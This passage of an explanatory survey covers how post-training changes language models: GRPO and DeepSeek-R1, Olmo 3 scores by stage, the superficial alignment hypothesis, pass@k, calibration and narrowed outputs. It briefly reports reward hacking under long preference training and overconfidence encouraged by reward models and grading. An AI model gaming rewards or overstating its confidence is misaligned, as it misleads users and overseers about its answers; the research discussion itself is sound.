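Suppose all 16 responses use the markers properly, so their rewards differ only in correctness, and four are correct. The mean of the correctness rewards is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program makes responses with positive advantages more likely and negative ones less likely. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a strong effect. If all 16 are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and the model learns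 nothing from that question.

GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the group average, which saves a lot of memory. But it usually needs many more responses per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. The reward is also quite coarse, because a correct response gets credit as a whole, including any faulty step that did not make the answer wrong.

GRPO's objective also contains a divergence penalty, but DeepSeek kept it weak by setting its coefficient, β, to 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement without tying it permanently to the base model. InstructGPT relied on the penalty to keep its reward model reliable. A weak penalty is less risky when a program checks the answers, because strange wording doesn't affect whether a number is correct.

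The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Its responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, without training examples that demonstrated either behavior.

Some of the early rise from 15.6% may have come from answering reliably in the required form rather than from better mathematics, since Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base often didn't try to answer. Allowing longer responses also helped. Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score further, to 86.7%, without changing the model.

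The gain from reinforcement learning varies widely between starting models. In DeepSeekMath, GRPO raised an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. The gain was much larger for Olmicro, a set of small open base models. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 37.4% to 77.3%. Ai2's own announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*, adds that even the smallest models in the set improved substantially in mathematics with relatively little compute. These models had already been trained on more than ordinary web text, since their mid-training used 100 billion selected tokens.

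R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built the released model, R1, by alternating the methods:

1. Instruction tuning on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance slightly.
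3. Rejection sampling and more instruction tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts this set at about 800,000 examples, including writing and other tasks without a checkable answer.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. To reduce bias, it ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected responses about equal in length overall. Even so, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

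### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Companies seldom publish a model's scores after each stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues did so for Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its post-training consisted of instruction tuning on synthetic thinking traces, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with an extended form of GRPO. More recent open projects have released similar material, such as the checkpoints after each of these stages in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and the preference pairs in *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

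The table gives the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning ran for 750 steps in the first release and 2,300 in the later Olmo 3.1. The last column gives the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same test, averaged over 14 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL | Noise |
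|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | – |
| OMEGA | Unusual mathematics problems | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
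| HumanEvalPlus | Short programs | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 0.5 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 0.9 |
| IFBench | Harder precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | – |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 0.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 1.5 |
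| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, as judged by a model | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 1.2 |
| Safety | Safe responses | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | – |

Ettinger and colleagues used the same response limit and sampling settings for all four versions, so differences in their scores come from training or noise. The noise is considerable on GPQA, where the scores span only 2.4 points.

The largest gain in mathematics came before the training stage shown in the first column. The base model scored below 45 on MATH, and the instruction-tuned model scored 95.6. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the base score comes from a separate set of tests for base models and the tuned model could use up to 32,768 tokens.

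DPO most clearly improved chat, by 9.5 points, and programming contests, by 6.1. It also improved results on AIME 2025 and logic puzzles, but slightly reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions. The reasoning gains probably came from the data, since Ettinger and colleagues chose contrasting pairs of responses specifically to improve reasoning, although preference training is often thought of as a way to shape tone and manners.

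Reinforcement learning changed instruction following the most. The IFBench score rose from 34.4 to 47.6 in the first 750 steps and to 68.1 after the longer run. The benchmark uses constraints that a program can check, such as limits on the form of a response, so it closely matches what this kind of training can reward. Most of the improvement in safety, and more than half of the improvement on AIME 2025 after DPO, came in the longer run. The chat score fell back to exactly its level after instruction tuning. PopQA ended lower than it began, and MMLU gained only about a point over all the stages, so neither preference training nor reinforcement learning added much factual knowledge.

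The 7-billion-parameter version mostly followed the same course. DPO raised its LiveCodeBench score from 67.8 to 75.1 and lowered its IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval to 88.2. However, its chat score also rose during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1. The larger model's loss of chat quality may therefore depend on the length of the run or the mixture of prompts rather than on reinforcement learning itself.

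The gains from each stage also depend on what came before it. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning achieved more when it followed DPO than when it followed instruction tuning directly, so the differences between columns slightly misstate what each method would achieve alone. The team stopped training at 2,300 steps because it had run out of computing power, and performance had not fully levelled off, so longer training might have raised the scores in the last column.

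## Does tuning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

The later stages of Olmo 3's training improved its instruction following and mathematics but not its factual recall, possibly because tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pre-training and adds little that is new. If so, a base model's low score may result more from the test than from a lack of ability.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

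*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough to tune a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model, LIMA, made by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no preference training. The researchers picked 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a research collection. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as Davinci-003's or better in 65%, although OpenAI had trained Davinci-003 on human preferences.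 Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, which suggests that tuning brought out an ability it already had.

The 43% includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. Most of the prompts were requests for advice, explanations or creative writing, where much of an answer's quality depends on how well it is organised. The study shows that 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant, but it doesn't show that tuning can't add abilities.

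Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned and base models token by token. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. The two models differed less as the answer went on.

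If tuning changes so little, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL that contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers in a polished style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Simple prompt without examples | URIAL prompt | Tuned version of the same model |
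|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt of about 1,000 tokens therefore closed most of the gap for the weakest model and all of it for the other two. But the open models, including those with URIAL, were still weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding.

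The token counts are also less conclusive than they seem, because at every position the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had started. Its predictions counted as agreement even where it might never have started that line of reasoning itself. A difference of a few tokens can change an entire solution.

### How little it takes to follow instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even more of the training signal. They tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA responses with the instructions deleted, so nothing in the data linked a request to its answer. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a normally tuned version of Llama-2-7B, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% against the same tuned version.

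This is probably because the base model could already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. But it assigned an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as more questions, than to either response. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes the same experiment and also concludes that models can process instructions before any tuning. This may partly explain why Alajrami and colleagues could damage every instruction in their training data and do so little harm.

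Even after training only on poems, Llama-2-7B could write a recipe or a biography on request, and it won 22.9% of comparisons. After training on chess games, it won only 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues then adjusted the original model's output with three handwritten rules, without changing its parameters. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

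Instruction data in the pre-training corpus could explain these results, as it might for the Qwen models that readily answered bare questions. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment with an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and got 43.7%. The results are strong evidence that a model needs very little tuning to follow instructions at all. It needs more tuning to follow them well, since a win rate of 24% is far below 50%.

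### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

If tuning mainly teaches style, a weak model tuned on a strong model's answers should pick up the strong model's style but not its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of exam knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT data.

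That finding doesn't hold for every benchmark and training set-up. Wang and colleagues raised a LLaMA model's MMLU and GSM8K scores by tuning it on shared conversations. Gudibande and colleagues got a large improvement on factual questions by training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of such questions. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from new knowledge and how much from practice at giving short factual answers.

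Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tried to separate the effect of teaching a model new knowledge from that of bringing out what it already has. They collected questions in medicine, history, engineering and law that a base model got wrong even with solved examples in its prompt. They then built one training set with the correct answers and another with wrong answers that matched what the model had already learned. Models tuned on the wrong answers did significantly better on the tests, including tests outside the subject they had been tuned on. Training on correct answers that contradicted what the model had learned apparently disrupted its use of its other knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites similar later work, reporting that tuning affects how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and that training it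 on new facts makes it invent more.

### Where more tuning data keeps helping

Reasoning is harder to fit into this picture. Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), tuned models from several families on increasing amounts of data and sorted their mistakes by type. Mistakes of style and format stopped declining after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning in mathematics and in questions that combine several facts kept improving. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

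P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, doubling the data would raise the score by 19%, and so would each further doubling until the score neared its ceiling. LIMA had found no such growth, but Zhou and colleagues had measured how helpful ChatGPT thought the answers were, and that may depend mainly on style. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that tuning for reasoning can help a model use facts from after its pre-training data ends, which is difficult to describe as a change of format.

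Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to small datasets, small parameter updates and the success of prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of these on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can call the pre-trained model. A prompt or a compressed parameter update counts towards the program's length.

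If a very short program is enough, nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. That would be compatible with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a model may need only a short program to reach a moderate score but a much longer one to gain the last few points. The hypothesis would then be about a particular score on a particular task, and it may hold for GSM8K but not for competition mathematics.

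### Counting problems solved in k attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows a different kind of test, because a program can check thousands of answers. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

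Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, therefore recommends generating a larger number, n, counting the correct ones, c, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67%, but that method is too low on average. The formula also requires the attempts to be independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, so a model that sees its earlier failures before trying again needs a different measure.

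A hypothetical base model solves each problem in a test on 5% of attempts. After tuning, it solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other half.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The tuned model is nine times as likely as the base model to succeed on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 14 or more attempts. Whether tuning improved the model therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

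### Base models catch up

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems, although the starting models in those tests had usually already been instruction-tuned.

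A model that gets hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

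They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. That efficiency could still improve, since pass@1 after training remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with all six algorithms they tried.

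The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model is weaker. It comes from measuring, on only two problems, how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's responses.

Tuning on a stronger model's outputs did raise the limit. DeepSeek had tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning traces generated by the much stronger R1, and the resulting model outperformed its base model at every value of k that Yue and colleagues tested. This is ordinary instruction tuning with unusual data, so the superficial alignment hypothesis can't be true of instruction tuning in general. Whether tuning creates new abilities depends on whether the examples contain something the base model couldn't have produced itself.

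### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would give a model abilities that its base model lacks. The ProRL project argued in 2025 that it does. The extended Olmo 3 run can't settle the question, because its 6-point gain on AIME 2025 is in average success, which could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of existing ones.

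GRPO should struggle to create new abilities because a model learns nothing from problems that it fails on every attempt, and those are the ones that most require a new approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and claims that deliberately choosing and ordering the training problems can get around this limitation. This is plausible, since a skill learned on a medium problem may let the model occasionally solve a harder one that it used to fail every time. It can then learn from those successes through ordinary training.

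### Rewards that carry no information

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to its answers, raised its score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so most of the gain seems to have come from abilities it already had. But Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model.

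The review describes three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability. This limit, called clipping, may favour whatever the model already tends to do, and for Qwen that includes reasoning in the form of program code, which happens to work well.
- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newly written benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
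- Clipping may be too weak to matter, and the deciding factor may be how strong the model is to begin with. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that part of the gain may also come from the model getting used to the chat format. Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base model's score, so its accuracy at the start of training was probably an underestimate. The version that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned gained very little, which supports this explanation. Format also made a large difference in the prompt tests by Liu and colleagues.

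*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that contamination wasn't responsible in its own experiments, because the data used for training in those experiments isn't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen could still have seen the test problems, though. The studies also used different prompts and clipping settings, so the cause remains unsettled. At the least, a gain on an old benchmark with a single model family is poor evidence that the model learned anything from reinforcement learning.

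*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) roughly estimates a model's dormant ability from how much the model improves when a coin toss decides its rewards. In one test, the training inputs were random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results differed sharply. The instruction apparently brought out useful behaviour that random updates could then reinforce.

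### A few decisive tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which of a trained model's tokens account for its higher score. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. They also tried simpler changes to the base model.

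| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, using its own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

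Changing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain and roughly doubled the length of the solutions. This corrects the argument from token counts, because a small number of changes can nearly double a score.

The opening word alone accounted for about a third of the gain, which looks like bringing out an existing ability. The later choices accounted for more, and fixed rules couldn't reproduce them. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at preset points cut its score by more than half. In the solutions to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model seems to have learned when to check and what to write next, which is a skill even if the base model already had every piece of it.

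With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' result at large k. The combination solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created new solutions, since the combination is a different system and 256 attempts can't cover everything a model might write. The combination also runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

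These experiments used fairly small models. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues used up to 32 billion in their main tests. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning on models of this size mostly makes existing abilities reliable, but weaker evidence about larger models trained for much longer.

### Possible in principle and reliable in use

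A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can in some sense solve it, but this helps a user only if something can pick out the right attempt. That may be practical for a program with a good set of tests. For most questions, nobody has the answer in advance, and the usual substitute is the model's most common answer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the base model found the correct answer to 11 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was correct for only 5. For the trained model, these numbers were 12 and 8, so training improved the answers a user could get much more than it increased the number of problems the model could occasionally solve.

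Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer, because the chances of success at each step multiply together, as they do for each token of an answer. Training that only made a model more reliable at steps it could already do would look like a new ability on a test of whole tasks.

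## What else does tuning change, and what does it cost?

Tuning also has side effects that a success rate doesn't show. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark measures only whether the model's top answer is right. If tuning raised the probability of that answer from 0.4 to 0.99, the model would be far more confident, but its score would stay the same.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, then answers another 100 with 95% confidence and gets 75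 right. The gaps are 0 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

Pre-training tends to produce good calibration because overconfidence raises the loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a set of two-option questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pre-training is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, but their claim that training finds these adjustments is partly conjecture.

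OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's calibration was worse after post-training than before. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that tuning can harm calibration even while accuracy improves.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, the tuned models averaged 71.8% accuracy and the base models 68.1%, but tuning raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the chat template raised the tuned models' accuracy to 72.9% and their error to 0.22. Between the base and tuned versions, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model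 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

The chat format matters more when someone asks a tuned model how confident it is in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when it was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. Part of a tuned model's overconfidence therefore comes from where the answer is placed, and a tester can remove that part without retraining.

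Several parts of the training process may be responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work finding that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Grading may contribute too, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

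For open questions, the probability of a particular wording is a poor measure of a model's confidence, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled many responses to each question, had another model reduce each one to a short answer, and used the share of the most common answer as the measure of confidence. By this measure, base models were reliably calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that models are calibrated only when they can predict their likely answer before they start writing, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation.

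### Why the outputs become less varied

Preference training can turn a small difference in reward into a nearly fixed choice. Before tuning, a model might be equally likely to write either of two opening lines for a story, which earn rewards of 1.0 and 1.2. If β is 0.1, the formula for the best compromise between reward and drift makes the second line exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4 times as likely as the first, so between the two, the model chooses the second 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. A reader might enjoy both openings, but the tuned model would almost always write the second.

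Padmakumar and He had reported by 2024 that tuned models produce less diverse text than base models. Jang, Kim and Lee measured this narrowing more directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) by asking models for random draws with known probabilities. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also concentrated on one number, though not all on the same one.

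GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the probabilities. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it always answered B, so the instruction did affect its output, but only by determining which answer was more likely.

Jang and colleagues measured such failures by total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

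P(x) is the share of calls that returned answer x, and Q(x) is the share specified in the prompt. The distance is 0 when P and Q match perfectly and 1 when they have no answers in common. For the model that always answers A, the distance is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.30.

To find out whether tuning was responsible, they compared base and tuned models on five targets, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options. The table gives the average distances.

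| Model family | Base | Tuned | Increase, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The base models weren't good random number generators either, and all of them did badly on both uneven five-way targets. One tuned model, Llama, did better than its base version on the 70/30 choice, where its distance from the target fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without preference training, so the reward formula can't be the whole explanation. Instruction data usually pairs each request with a single response, and this may itself teach a model to settle on one.

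The distance grew at every stage of tuning in OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage builds on the last, so these figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do alone. Additional training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the pre-training of Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

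These comparisons have a weakness, because the base models saw three solved examples in the prompt while the tuned models got only the request in the chat template. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with the examples in every prompt. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's and added increasing amounts of the difference to the base model. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. About three-quarters of the original gap remained under identical prompts, and the rest probably came from the prompt format.

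Users can't undo this by raising the temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. GPT-4o's probabilities on the 70/30 choice were so lopsided that restoring the right proportions would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The model still had the information it needed. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list 20 draws in one response, or to state the probabilities, the average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This affects researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. When GPT-4o played 100 people with different backgrounds, its pooled answers to 100 opinion questions were 0.46 away from the real results, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once to estimate the results. If a study needs an answer from each simulated person, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduces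 the distance to 0.36.

Narrower outputs also fit the pass@k results, in which base models gained more than tuned ones from extra attempts.

### Filling gaps in code

OpenAI had already found that preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some benchmarks. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, looked for a similar loss in programming. During pre-training, code models often learn to fill a gap between two pieces of code, which editors use to suggest missing lines. Special tokens mark the code before the gap, the code after it and the place where the model should write.

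The table compares base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. In the first three tests, the model fills in a missing middle section of code, and in the last two, it finishes a function from a written description.

| Size | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
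| 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

Tuning lowered ten of the twelve infilling scores and raised every completion score. On SAFIM, which covers several programming languages, scores fell more for larger models. The 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder fell from 64.3 to 11.0 on that test. A drop that steep probably has more to do with the form of the model's output than with its knowledge of programming.

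Chang and colleagues read 50 failures per model on each benchmark. On HumanEval Infilling, superfluous code accounted for 10% of the failures of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 48% of the tuned model's. The tuned model often wrote past the end of the gap. Some of the gains from tuning have a similar explanation. On ClassEval completion, 52% of the base model's failures contained irrelevant text, compared with 6% of the tuned model's. The losses and gains from tuning therefore depend partly on whether a model writes only what the task calls for. ClassEval infilling accepts only an exact copy of the original line, so a tuned model would also lose points for writing a different line that works.

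Alibaba doesn't publish the data it used for tuning, so Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves on two public datasets. The average infilling score fell only from 66.1 to 64.6, much less than in Alibaba's own version. This small average loss is weak evidence, though, because individual scores moved erratically during training, with SAFIM ranging from 37.4 to 50.9. The BigCodeBench completion score fell from 39.7 to 27.9, although it had improved in Alibaba's version. Which abilities get worse, and by how much, therefore depends heavily on the tuning data. The model needed very little data to learn to follow instructions. With 5% of the first dataset, it scored 81.7 on HumanEval, the same as at the end of training.

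### Repeated words

Tuning also changes how a model uses words it has already read. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) studied this with repetition priming, a psychology method that measures how much an earlier encounter with a word helps someone process it again. Seven base models and eight tuned ones classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 nouns appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, and earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

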